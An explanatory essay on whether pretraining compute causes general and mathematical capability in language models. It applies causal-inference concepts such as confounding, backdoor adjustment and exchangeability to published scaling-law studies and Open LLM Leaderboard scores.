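# Does Base-Model Compute Cause General and Mathematical Capability? Causal Inference from Published Model Evaluations

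## What it means for training compute to cause a capability

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Pretraining on trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) produces a base model. Post-training covers all later training, starting with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and often continuing with reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers over worse ones. Base-model compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used in pretraining. Researchers measure a model's capabilities on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers.

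Published models trained with more compute tend to score higher, but this correlation doesn't show that compute caused the higher scores. Developers who can afford the largest training runs may also have better data and more experience, either of which could raise scores. Separating these influences without rerunning the training is a problem in causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what would happen if somebody changed something.

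### Two base models with similar compute

Llama-3-8B, from Meta, and Qwen2.5-7B, from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, came out in 2024 and are far weaker than the best current models. But their developers published the size of each network and the amount of text that went into it, which is enough to estimate compute with the usual rule:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, or 4N. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives this count but omits a term for the length of text the model processes at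 once, because that term was small for the models in the study.

Meta lists 8 billion parameters and "15T+" tokens in its model card. Qwen lists 7.61 billion parameters, and the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 18 trillion tokens for the series as a whole. That makes:

- Llama-3-8B: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs
- Qwen2.5-7B: 6 × (7.61 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.2 × 10²³ FLOPs

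The 14% gap is too small to take seriously. Researchers disagree about what N should include. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that some leave out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors, while others count all parameters. Without the embedding parameters, Qwen2.5-7B has 6.53 billion parameters and its estimate falls to 7.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, a change as large as the gap. *Estimation*, the guide to the research group Epoch AI's database of models, gives even the most confident entries a margin of error of a factor of three in either direction. For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the rule gives 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.8 × 10²⁵, though Meta may well have used the same rule.

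So the two models had about the same compute. Their scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, whose second version uses six benchmarks. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, list them for the base models, before any post-training:

| Benchmark | What it contains | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
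|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) | 23 varied reasoning tasks on which earlier models did worse than people | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest tier of a collection of school competition problems | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 0.33 | 0.32 |
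| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about long invented stories, such as murder mysteries | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects, with up to ten options | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Qwen2.5-7B leads Llama-3-8B by 8 points on BBH and scores more than four times as high on MATH Level 5. Their tie on GPQA means little, since guessing among its four options already gets 25%. Scores depend a good deal on how the tester poses the questions. Llama-3-8B gets 46% on BBH on the leaderboard, 57.7% in the Qwen team's tests and 61.1% in Meta's. The direction of the gap is more consistent. Qwen2.5-7B also leads in the Qwen team's own tests, by 70.4% to 57.7% on BBH and by 49.8% to 20.5% on MATH.

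Training data is the most obvious possible explanation. For Qwen2.5, the team added the data behind Qwen2.5-Math, a specialised mathematical model, to pretraining, used larger models to write synthetic mathematical text, and cut back on e-commerce and social media pages. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta also prepared and curated its pretraining data more carefully than for earlier Llama models. The two models differ in other ways too, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

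The two models in this pair used roughly the same compute, so comparing them provides no evidence about how changing compute would affect mathematical performance. The comparison does show that compute alone does not determine the score, and it gives a sense of how large the differences between developers can be.

### Potential outcomes

The standard way to make "compute causes capability" precise is to imagine the same training run at two levels of compute. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define effects of this kind for a training recipe, meaning everything about a run that the developer controls: architecture, data, optimiser settings, even random seeds. Write ψ for the recipe and Y(c) for the score it would yield with c FLOPs. The effect of raising compute from c to c′ is then

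τ = E[Y(c′) | ψ] − E[Y(c) | ψ]

where E is an average over whatever chance variation remains between runs. Y(c) and Y(c′) are the potential outcomes. For any actual run only one of them exists as a number that someone can look up. Llama-3-8B has a MATH score at 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, and its score at twice that is a counterfactual.

We also can't observe Qwen2.5-7B trained with double the compute, but Qwen2.5-14B comes fairly close. It has about twice the parameters and, if both models were trained on the 18 trillion tokens, used about twice the compute. Jin and colleagues report that the 14B base model scores 0.29 on MATH Level 5 and 0.61 on BBH, compared with 0.23 and 0.54 for the 7B base model. Doubling compute within one developer's recipe is thus associated with a 6-point gain in mathematics, while switching developers at equal compute is associated with an 18-point difference. These figures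 aren't reliable because they come from one run of each model. Still, only the first comparison resembles the effect in the definition.

The definition also makes each effect specific to one training recipe. Studies that pool models from many developers estimate an average effect across recipes, which may differ from the effect for any particular recipe. Ten times the compute might improve mathematical capability much less under a recipe with hardly any mathematical text than under another.

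### Causal graphs, confounders and adjustment

In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B if the other variables were held fixed. A minimal graph for language models has arrows from compute to the score, from the developer to both compute and training data, and from data to the score. Compute and the score can therefore be associated because compute affects the score, and also because the developer influences both compute and the data that affects the score. Someone who sees only compute and scores sees the two associations combined.

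In this graph the developer is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome. Calendar time is also a confounder. König and colleagues point out that newer models differ from older ones in architecture and in how closely their data resembles the benchmarks.

A hypothetical example shows how much confounding can distort the comparison. Suppose 50 base models were trained on maths-rich data and 50 on ordinary web text. Of the maths-rich models, 40 had high compute, but only 10 of the ordinary ones did. On a mathematics test, ordinary models score 5 with low compute and 10 with high compute, while maths-rich models score 20 and 25. High compute therefore adds 5 points in both groups. But the high-compute models average 22 and the low-compute models average 8, a raw difference of 14 points.

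Adjustment repairs this by comparing like with like and then averaging over the groups in their overall proportions. The backdoor formula (after the "back door" path that runs through the common cause) is

E[Y | do(C = c)] = Σₓ E[Y | C = c, X = x] · P(X = x)

The notation do(C = c) means setting compute to c by intervention, rather than finding a model that already has that amount. X is the set of confounders. In the example, the formula gives 17.5 for high compute and 12.5 for low, which yields the correct difference of 5.

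Jin and colleagues apply this formula to the leaderboard with fine-tuning as the treatment and the logarithm of pretraining compute as X. They warn that the estimates would not be causal if, for example, people who wanted a good mathematical model chose Qwen as their starting point more often, and they consider the required assumption hard to defend. When compute is the treatment, X has to include the data mix and the rest of the training recipe, most of which developers don't publish.

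That required assumption is exchangeability, which means that, after adjustment, models with different compute would have had the same average score if their compute had been equal. In symbols, Y(c) is independent of C given X. If a laboratory tries several data mixes in small runs and then uses the most compute on the best one, the high-compute model would have scored higher than the others even at equal compute. Exchangeability then fails unless X records the data mix. Leaderboard data cannot test exchangeability, however much of it there is, because the test would need potential outcomes that are never observed. König and colleagues treat exchangeability as a matter of internal validity, one of four kinds of validity in their framework.

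Overlap (or positivity) requires the compute levels of interest to occur within each group that the adjustment compares, and people can check whether they do. The largest open Qwen2.5 model has 72 billion parameters, which at 18 trillion tokens comes to about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Llama 3's largest model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, far more than any model in that series, so there is no data for a comparison at that level within the Qwen2.5 recipe.

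Overlap fails completely if the analyst adjusts for the base model. Jin and colleagues matched 3,360 leaderboard entries to their base models, and every fine-tuned descendant of Llama-3-8B has the same base-model compute, 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. Differences among those descendants (within-base variation) can provide evidence about fine-tuning but not about base-model compute, which varies only between base models. A table with thousands of rows may therefore contain only a few dozen distinct values of base-model compute.

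Another assumption, usually unstated, is that one run's treatment does not affect other runs' outcomes. Published models do not always satisfy it. The Qwen team used Qwen2 models to filter the pretraining data for Qwen2.5 and to write part of it. Qwen2.5's scores therefore reflect some of the benefit of Qwen2's compute, but 6ND for Qwen2.5 does not include that compute.

### Mediators, and two meanings of "upstream"

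A mediator lies on the path from cause to effect. If more compute improves general reasoning and better general reasoning improves mathematics, then general reasoning mediates part of the effect of compute on mathematics. An analyst who compares only models with equal BBH scores blocks that path, which removes part of the effect rather than removing bias, as adjusting for a confounder would. At best, the comparison estimates the direct effect of compute on mathematics, by routes that bypass general reasoning, and this may be close to zero even when the total effect is large.

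Whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator can depend on how developers behave. Data composition is a confounder if some laboratories both care more about mathematics and have more compute, but a mediator if a larger token budget leads a developer to look for new sources. Qwen2.5 could fit either case, because its token count rose from 7 trillion to 18 trillion at the same time as the extra mathematical and synthetic text was added.

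This picture puts capabilities in an order. Upstream capabilities come early, and changing them changes others. The usual candidates are general reasoning and knowledge, which BBH and MMLU-Pro measure imperfectly. Specialised capabilities come late, and the main example is advanced mathematical reasoning. Jin and colleagues use the words this way, though the order they infer may or may not be right. König and colleagues instead use "upstream" for outcomes such as training loss (the model's error in predicting text) and "downstream" for benchmark scores. They would therefore call BBH downstream, even though it measures something upstream in Jin and colleagues' sense.

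### More FLOPs can mean different treatments

To test whether a drug works, a trial must give every treated patient the same drug. The same increase in training compute, however, can be several different treatments, because compute is a product, C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A developer can quadruple compute by using four times the parameters, four times the tokens, or twice as many of each.

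Two models trained with the same dose of compute, measured in FLOPs, can have clearly different outcomes depending on how that compute is split between parameters and data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) compares Chinchilla with an earlier model, Gopher, which was trained with the same compute. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and was trained on four times as much data. It beat Gopher across a large range of tasks, and it averaged 67.5% on MMLU (the predecessor of MMLU-Pro), an improvement of more than 7%.

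The same work modelled pretraining loss with separate terms for parameters and tokens, in a formula that *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, restates:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the loss that no amount of training removes. With a fixed budget, D equals C/(6N), so a larger network trains on fewer tokens, and the best split balances the two terms. When α and β are equal, setting the derivative to zero gives D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), which is the same at every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that with α near 0.35 and B about 2.85 times A, the ratio is the familiar 20 tokens per parameter.

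Many published models are trained far above that ratio. Llama-3-8B had about 1,900 tokens per parameter and Qwen2.5-7B about 2,400. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers overtrain small models on purpose because they are cheap to run. At Llama-3-8B's ratio, the formula with the constants above predicts that quadrupling compute through parameters cuts the reducible part of the loss (everything above E) by about 32%, while quadrupling it through tokens cuts it by about 6.5%. These figures extrapolate well past the 500 billion tokens of the original experiments, and loss isn't a mathematics score, so only the roughly fivefold contrast deserves any weight. A regression on log FLOPs would treat the two increases as identical.

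By contrast, *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024) reports preliminary results in which performance depends mostly on total compute, however the developer divides it between model size and training data. If that holds across the models on a leaderboard, pooling models with different splits does less harm. The comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher is hard to reconcile with the claim that the split never matters much, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that moderate departures from the best ratio matter little, which the formula also predicts.

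Repeating data creates another version of the treatment. Epoch AI multiplies by the number of passes through the data (epochs), so two passes over 7 trillion tokens count the same as one pass over 14 trillion, regardless of how much the second pass teaches a model compared with fresh text. Several things can also vary at once within a model family. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), the smallest model, Qwen2-0.5B, was trained on 12 trillion tokens, while the other standard models were trained on about 7 trillion. Qwen2's pretraining data also included instruction data, so its "base" compute includes some of what other developers do in post-training.

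Other parts of the training recipe may also change with scale. The best learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) usually falls as models grow, so a comparison that held it fixed while adding parameters would partly measure the harm from a bad setting. Developers follow a scaling recipe that adjusts such settings with size, and the Qwen team fitted formulas for this purpose. Developers may also revise the data mix for each larger run. "The effect of compute" could reasonably include or exclude either kind of change.

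Several causal questions result, and they can have different answers for the same model:

- How much would the score rise with a larger network, given the same tokens and suitably adjusted training settings?
- How much would it rise with more fresh text from the same mix, at the same network size?
- What would further passes over the existing text add?
- What would a larger budget achieve if the developer split it in the best way between parameters and tokens but kept the data mix?
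- What would it achieve if the developer were free to redesign everything, data included?

Each of these questions also has two versions, one about the base model's own score and one about the score after post-training. A controlled experiment can be designed to answer any of them. In the published record, developers with more compute have usually changed their data and methods as well, so comparisons between base models come closest to answering the question about free redesign. Even then, they mix changes that the budget made possible with changes those developers would have made anyway.

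## Scaling laws fitted across published models

Researchers usually measure how performance depends on compute by training one recipe at several scales and fitting a curve to the results. Few can afford to do this, and a public model family typically has only three to five sizes. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead fits curves across about 100 models that other people had already trained. This is difficult because models from different developers can get different scores with the same compute, as with Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The paper therefore assumes that scores depend on a few latent capabilities, and that the rate at which compute converts into those capabilities differs between model families.

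### From scores to capabilities

The main dataset has 77 base models from 21 families, with scores on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending for an everyday description). Ruan and colleagues reduce these scores with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores on which the models differ most, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

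The first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three for about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second gives more weight to mathematics and code, and the third to programming. Ruan and colleagues interpret them as measures of general, reasoning and programming capability. The 80% figure means models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. This pattern would look the same whether compute, better data or a later release date had made those models good.

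The method has three equations:

S_m = γB_m

S_m ≈ θ_f log C_m + ν_f

Y_m ≈ σ(βᵀS_m + α)

For model m, B_m is the list of benchmark scores, γ holds the component weights, and S_m is the list of three capabilities they produce. C_m is base-model compute, while θ_f and ν_f are the slope and starting level of family f. Y_m is accuracy on another task. The sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that keeps predictions between 0 and 1. The weights γ, β and α are the same for every family, so the method assumes that all families share the same capabilities. Jin and colleagues later found, however, that the components differ by base model.

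Only the second equation contains compute. Within families whose models share a training recipe, the first component rises almost linearly with log compute, with R² (the share of variance that the line explains) above 0.9. This is weak evidence for a family of three, such as Llama-2, because a line fitted to three unrelated points has an R² above 0.9 about a fifth of the time. Families with many sizes provide stronger evidence. The second and third components fit a line less closely.

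### Converting one family's compute into another's

Within one family, the equations combine into a line, βᵀS_m + α = w_f log C_m + b_f. Ruan and colleagues use this line to express any model's capability as the compute that a reference family would need to match it:

log C̄ = (βᵀS_m + α − b_f) / w_f

The reference family is Llama-2. For GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting (which gets the model to write out its steps), the right-hand side of the equation for the Llama-2 line is 2.04 log₁₀ C̄ − 5.53, with C̄ in units of 10²¹ FLOPs.

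Qwen1.5-7B used an estimated 1.68 × 10²³ FLOPs. Its scores on the seven benchmarks other than GSM8K give βᵀS_m + α ≈ 0.05, which the sigmoid converts to a predicted accuracy of 51%. For the same model, log₁₀ C̄ = 5.58/2.04 ≈ 2.735, so C̄ is about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOPs. By this measure, a Llama-2 model would need a little over three times Qwen1.5-7B's compute to match it. As a check, the same calculation for Llama-2-7B gives 8.0 × 10²² FLOPs, close to the 8.4 × 10²² that Meta used.

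However, the compute ratio between the two families varies. It falls from 3.2 to 1.9 for Qwen1.5-72B, and is about 2.2 for Qwen1.5-7B on GSM8K without chain-of-thought prompting. "Compute efficiency" is also a loose name for the difference between the families, because it covers everything about a developer's training recipe that 6ND leaves out. The Phi models look extraordinarily efficient, and Ruan and colleagues think this is probably because their developers trained them on text written by other models, and the estimate omits the compute used to generate that text.

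### Which variation identifies the slope

The starting level ν_f absorbs every constant difference between families, including how much text each developer used. The slope θ_f therefore comes only from comparing sizes within a family, and here the data have a peculiarity. Meta trained all three Llama-2 sizes on 2 trillion tokens. All eight Pythia models had 0.3 trillion tokens, and all eight OPT models 0.18 trillion. When D is constant,

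log C = log N + log 6D

and the last term never changes. The slope for compute is then exactly the slope for parameter count, and these families contain no information about what more text would do.

Some model families vary both parameter count and training tokens. Qwen1.5 runs from 0.5 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens to 72 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens. Compute rises 180-fold over that range, but parameters account for about 96% of the increase on a log scale. In Falcon, they account for 69%, even though the largest model was trained on ten times as many tokens as the smallest.

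The slope of a scaling law fitted across published models helps estimate the effect of training a larger network on the same text. Using it to estimate the effect of longer training is risky for small overtrained models, because the Chinchilla formula predicts that they benefit much less from extra tokens than from extra parameters.

### Why good predictions don't establish an effect

Ruan and colleagues tested their method by fitting it to 47 models with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and predicting the scores of the other 30. They chose several tasks, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because small models score near chance and larger ones improve abruptly. For two arithmetic tasks, they made the test harder by cutting the compute limit to a quarter. The components predicted the larger models' scores much more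 accurately than training FLOPs did.

"Observational Scaling Laws" also published its fitted formulas in May 2024, before many of the models later used to test them existed. By September, the formulas had been tested on 20 new models, including Llama-3.1-405B, and their forecasts were reasonably accurate. The forecast for GSM8K without chain-of-thought prompting was somewhat off, though still better than one based on compute.

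This is good evidence for the third equation, but that equation predicts scores from other scores. To forecast how well a large model will unscramble words, a researcher first has to run that model on MMLU, HellaSwag and the other benchmarks. The method even predicted GPT-4's performance on tests of AI agents, although OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute. These predictions could succeed even if compute had no effect, as long as whatever did improve the models improved many benchmarks together.

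When Ruan and colleagues used training FLOPs to predict scores across model families, the forecasts were usually poor, which they attributed to the families not being comparable. But FLOPs predicted BBH scores reasonably well, perhaps because averaging over many tasks removes noise.

Even if a scaling law predicted capability accurately from compute, it would not show how much raising compute alone improves capability. If a developer filters the training text more carefully for each larger model in a family, a line fitted to the smaller models may predict the next one very well, as long as the developer keeps improving the filtering. But raising only the compute in the smallest model's recipe would improve capability less than the line implies, because the line also includes the gains from better filtering.

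This worry is smaller for families such as Llama-2, Pythia and OPT, where the amount of training text stays fixed and the recipe changes little. Their slopes are probably the closest estimates of a causal effect in this dataset, though only of the effect of parameter count under three recipes that are now old. Ruan and colleagues caution that models within a family may differ in efficiency and that leaked benchmark questions may distort scores. They also say that their approach does not carry over directly to questions about pretraining.

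### Sloth: shared slopes and separate tokens

With a separate slope for every family, nobody can forecast a family from a single small model. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, get around this by assuming that families differ in their starting level but share their slopes. They also stop treating compute as one quantity. In their model, skill k of a model from family i with s parameters and t training tokens is

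θ_ik(s, t) = α_ik + β_k1 log s + β_k2 log t + β_k3 log s · log t

A model based on FLOPs alone is the special case where β_k1 = β_k2 and β_k3 = 0. Benchmark scores depend on a few skills through an S-shaped curve, much as in the earlier method. For 12 benchmarks, three skills and 53 families (counting base and instruction-tuned versions separately), Sloth fits 228 parameters, while a model that gives each family its own starting level on each benchmark fits 672.

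This test is more relevant to compute than the earlier one. Maia Polo and colleagues give the method data on only the smallest model in a family, then predict the larger models' benchmark scores from their size and token count. Averaged over families, the errors are often lower than those of baselines that use FLOPs, including one that predicts principal components from FLOPs. The errors are also similar to or lower than those of a version that uses size and tokens but fits each benchmark separately. This suggests that gains from scale are similar enough across families for data from one family to help predict another.

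In a family with a fixed token count, α_ik and β_k2 log t are both constants, so no amount of data from that family can separate them. The estimated token slope therefore depends on the minority of families whose token count changed between sizes, and on whatever else their developers changed at the same time.

The interaction term is meant to describe how size and text work together, but it may partly reflect which developers had better recipes. With t fixed, the slope for size is β_k1 + β_k3 log t, so families trained on different amounts of text should show different slopes. Maia Polo and colleagues motivate the term by comparing Pythia, which was trained on little text and whose scores barely rise with size, with Qwen2, which was trained on much more and whose scores rise steeply. But Qwen2 also came later and had a different data mix, which could explain part of the difference in slope.

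The skill labelled "reasoning" depends mainly on parameter count and only slightly on training tokens. It draws on the mathematics benchmarks MATH and GSM8K, but also on BBH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU.

### A latent variable framework, and a different answer for mathematics

Several of the same researchers reached a different result a year later. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, keep the same three inputs and the shared slopes, but tie each skill to one "anchor" benchmark so that it has a clear meaning. They use four: MATH, IFEval, HellaSwag and BBH. The slopes, with standard errors in brackets, are:

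| Skill | Log parameters | Log tokens | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.432 (0.051) | 0.774 (0.086) | 0.026 (0.024) |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 0.190 (0.055) | 0.324 (0.088) | 0.154 (0.034) |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 0.840 (0.064) | 0.384 (0.076) | −0.039 (0.015) |
| Logic and language (BBH) | 0.656 (0.107) | 0.445 (0.154) | 0.010 (0.050) |

Here, mathematical performance depends more on training tokens than on model size, while BBH performance depends more on size. Part of the disagreement with Sloth must come from definitions, since Sloth combines MATH and BBH into a single reasoning skill. I suspect the treatment of model families also contributes.

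In Sloth, each family's starting level is a free parameter. Cai and colleagues instead treat it as a random draw from a normal distribution, independent of the family's model sizes and token counts. A family with only one model then still helps estimate the slopes, because the method compares it with other families. This matters a lot because the dataset has 285 models in 170 families, an average of fewer than two per family.

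This approach relies on the strong assumption that developers who used more text did not, on average, have better recipes in other respects. Qwen2.5 is an exception, because the Qwen team trained it on both more text and more mathematical data than Qwen2. If other developers did the same, the token slope for mathematics includes some of the benefit of better data. The standard errors don't account for this possibility. Cai and colleagues prove that their estimates converge on the true parameters as the number of families grows, but the proof assumes that the model is correct, and it concerns associations rather than causal effects.

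Both studies also calculate how to divide a fixed budget between parameters and text, and the answers show how little weight the slopes can bear:

| Study and skill | Compute (FLOPs) | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia Polo and colleagues, reasoning | 3.3 × 10²² | 31 billion | 0.18 trillion |
| Cai and colleagues, mathematics | 6.4 × 10²² | 0.71 billion | 15 trillion |
| Cai and colleagues, BBH | 6.4 × 10²² | 71 billion | 0.15 trillion |

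The second row has about 21,000 tokens per parameter and the third about two. A formula that is nearly linear in the two logarithms has almost no penalty for extreme ratios of tokens to parameters, so the best split of compute between parameters and text falls at the edge of the permitted range. The Chinchilla formula has separate diminishing returns for parameters and text, so its optimum falls between the extremes.

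The framework does better at forecasting. Cai and colleagues compute 95% prediction intervals for models they left out of the fit, such as Qwen2-72B and Llama-3-70B, and nearly all the intervals contain the observed scores. The intervals are wide for GPQA and MuSR, where scores don't rise consistently with parameter count. This tests whether the stated uncertainty is accurate, but it doesn't compare the framework's average error with that of Sloth or of Ruan and colleagues' method.

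### Do the components measure capabilities?

All these methods give names such as "reasoning" to quantities extracted statistically from scores. In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) asks whether these names are justified. In psychology, construct validity refers to whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Tests of the same ability should correlate with each other, and less with tests of other abilities.

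Kearns mainly argues that the first principal component is a proxy for model size. Across 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 BBH subtasks, Kearns finds that this component always explains at least 73% of the variance. In a typical fit, a curve in log parameter count accounts for about 53% of the variation in the component.

A second objection concerns noise. Principal component analysis has no separate term for the quirks of a single benchmark, such as a confusing answer format, so these can leak into the supposed capabilities. Factor analysis, the standard tool in psychology, does have one:

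x = Lf + e

Here x is a model's list of scores, f its capabilities, L the weights that connect them, and e the error specific to each test. Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, also makes each capability depend on log parameter count plus a residual. It transforms the scores so that accuracy is an S-shaped function of capability.

To compare the methods, Kearns hides one BBH subtask at a time and extracts five capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then fits a regression from those capabilities to the hidden subtask on the weakest 80% of models and uses it to predict the scores of the strongest 20%. On the transformed scale, the mean squared error is 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for parameter count alone.

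The structured model predicts better than principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.637). Most of the difference comes from one subtask, on working out when somebody could have done something, where the structured model's error is 5.9 and that of principal components is 10.1. Without that subtask, the average errors are 0.89 and 0.99. The thesis presents this as an improvement in predictive power, which overstates the result. The gap between either method and parameter count alone is much larger.

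The evidence on the dominant factor is also mixed. An ordinary factor analysis gives one factor with 72% of the shared variance, while the structured model splits it into factors with 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the single general factor was an artifact of model size. But the split is almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%) when the structured model uses the transformed scores without information about size, so the transformation seems to explain the split. Adding size improves two measures of fit that penalize complexity, but slightly worsens the measures of absolute fit.

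The first component's correlation with size doesn't show that it is merely a proxy for size. If larger networks do have more general capability, a good measure of general capability will also correlate with size, so both Kearns's account and the causal account predict this correlation. Something other than size also moves the scores together. After Kearns removes the part of each score that parameter count predicts, the average correlation between subtasks falls only from 0.64 to 0.48.

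Training text is one candidate. Kearns's model includes parameter count but not token count, so it treats two 8-billion-parameter models as equal in scale even if one was trained on ten times as much text. Post-training is another candidate, because the leaderboard includes many fine-tuned versions of the same base models. Kearns describes the structured model as purely observational and makes no causal claim for it.

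## Training compute and scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Most entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are fine-tuned models, and Hugging Face ran all entries on the same six benchmarks. Two analyses relate these scores to base-model compute, and several researchers worked on both. Jin and colleagues measured how closely scores follow compute among officially released models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how high the best post-trained models score at each level of compute.

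### How closely scores follow compute

Jin and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve with an extra term for fine-tuning:

Y ≈ L / (1 + exp(−k(log C − log C₀))) + αT + b

Y is a benchmark score and C is base-model compute. L, k and C₀ set the height, steepness and midpoint of the curve, and b shifts it up or down. T is 1 for a fine-tuned model and 0 for a base model, so α is the number of points associated with fine-tuning. The table gives R² for the whole equation, then α, then a second estimate of fine-tuning's effect, calculated with the backdoor formula.

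| Benchmark | R² | Fine-tuning term α | Backdoor estimate for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | −4.1 | −4.4 |
| BBH | 0.57 | −1.7 | −0.9 |
| GPQA | 0.48 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| MATH Level 5 | 0.41 | +0.7 | +3.7 |
| IFEval | 0.36 | +12.8 | +13.9 |
| MuSR | 0.18 | +1.7 | +1.6 |

The equation fits MMLU-Pro and BBH better than MATH. Jin and colleagues conjecture that MMLU-Pro, BBH and GPQA mostly test knowledge, which fine-tuning hardly changes, while mathematics and instruction following are easier to improve after pretraining. If so, compute would matter most for general capability, and post-training would have more effect on mathematics.

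The R² values are weak evidence for this. R² measures how tightly scores cluster around the curve, not how steeply the curve rises. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B differ by 18 points on MATH at nearly equal compute, and such gaps lower R² for MATH even if compute has a large effect. R² also includes the variation that the fine-tuning term explains. On IFEval that term is nearly 13 points, so compute alone may explain much less than 36% of the variation.

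The R² values don't neatly separate general benchmarks from mathematical ones either. GPQA's R² of 0.48 is closer to MATH's than to MMLU-Pro's, and MuSR, a test of general multi-step reasoning, has the lowest R² of all. Many models score not far above guessing on GPQA and MuSR, which leaves less real variation for compute to explain.

The R² values also have no error bars. A standard approximation for the standard error of R² is 2R(1 − R²)/√n, where n is the number of independent models. With 100 independent models, the gap of 0.16 between BBH and MATH would have a standard error of about 0.10 if the errors in the two R² values were uncorrelated. They are probably correlated, because both values come from the same models, and that could make the standard error smaller. But models from one developer share data and methods, so 100 official releases provide less information than 100 independent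 models. The gap could easily be real, but chance could also explain most of it.

Scores also depend on how the leaderboard marked the answers. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the original program looked for the final answer in one exact sentence and marked many correct answers wrong when a model phrased them differently. After Hugging Face regraded all 3,751 models submitted by then, MATH scores rose by 4.66 points on average. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models. DeepSeek's rose because its models usually put the answer in a box that the old program couldn't read. Comparing developers at equal compute using the original scores would have badly underrated Qwen.

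Jin and colleagues' dataset has 4,576 entries, more than existed when Hugging Face did the regrading, so it probably contains the corrected scores. The MATH test has 1,324 problems, which gives a score of 23% a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the choice of problems explains little of the scatter in MATH scores.

### The estimated effects of fine-tuning

In the last column of the table, Jin and colleagues treat fine-tuning as the cause and use compute only for adjustment. Their calculation could give the same six numbers whether extra compute raised scores a lot or not at all, so none of the six is an estimate of compute's effect.

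The numbers are in points on the leaderboard's normalised scale. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* gives the conversion:

normalised score = 100 × (raw score − guessing score) / (1 − guessing score)

GPQA questions have four options, so a raw accuracy of 60% becomes 46.7, and anything below 25% becomes 0. The estimated loss of 2.2 points on GPQA is therefore about 1.7 percentage points of raw accuracy. MATH and IFEval need no correction for guessing.

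For five of the benchmarks, the backdoor estimate is close to the α from the S-shaped curve. For MATH, it is about five times as large, at 3.7 points compared with 0.7. The equation with α adds the same number of points for fine-tuning at every level of compute, while the gain can vary in the backdoor formula. The gain does seem to vary. Jin and colleagues found that Qwen-based models gain more from fine-tuning in mathematics and instruction following than Llama-based models, and lose more in general reasoning. The two calculations may also cover different models, since the curve is based only on official releases.

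These estimates are causal only under exchangeability. If people who want a strong mathematical model tend to choose Qwen, as Jin and colleagues warn, the Qwen descendants will have had more mathematical fine-tuning than the Llama descendants. Jin and colleagues leave open how to solve this problem with observational data.

Even a simpler kind of selection could produce an effect of this size. Suppose half of the base-model entries are Llama-3-8B and half are Qwen2.5-7B, with MATH scores of 5 and 23, but 80% of the fine-tuned entries are based on Qwen. If fine-tuning changed nothing, the base models would average 14 and the fine-tuned models 19.4. The estimated effect of fine-tuning under the formula would then be 5.4 points, more than the actual estimate. Adjusting for compute would not remove this error, because the two base models used almost the same amount.

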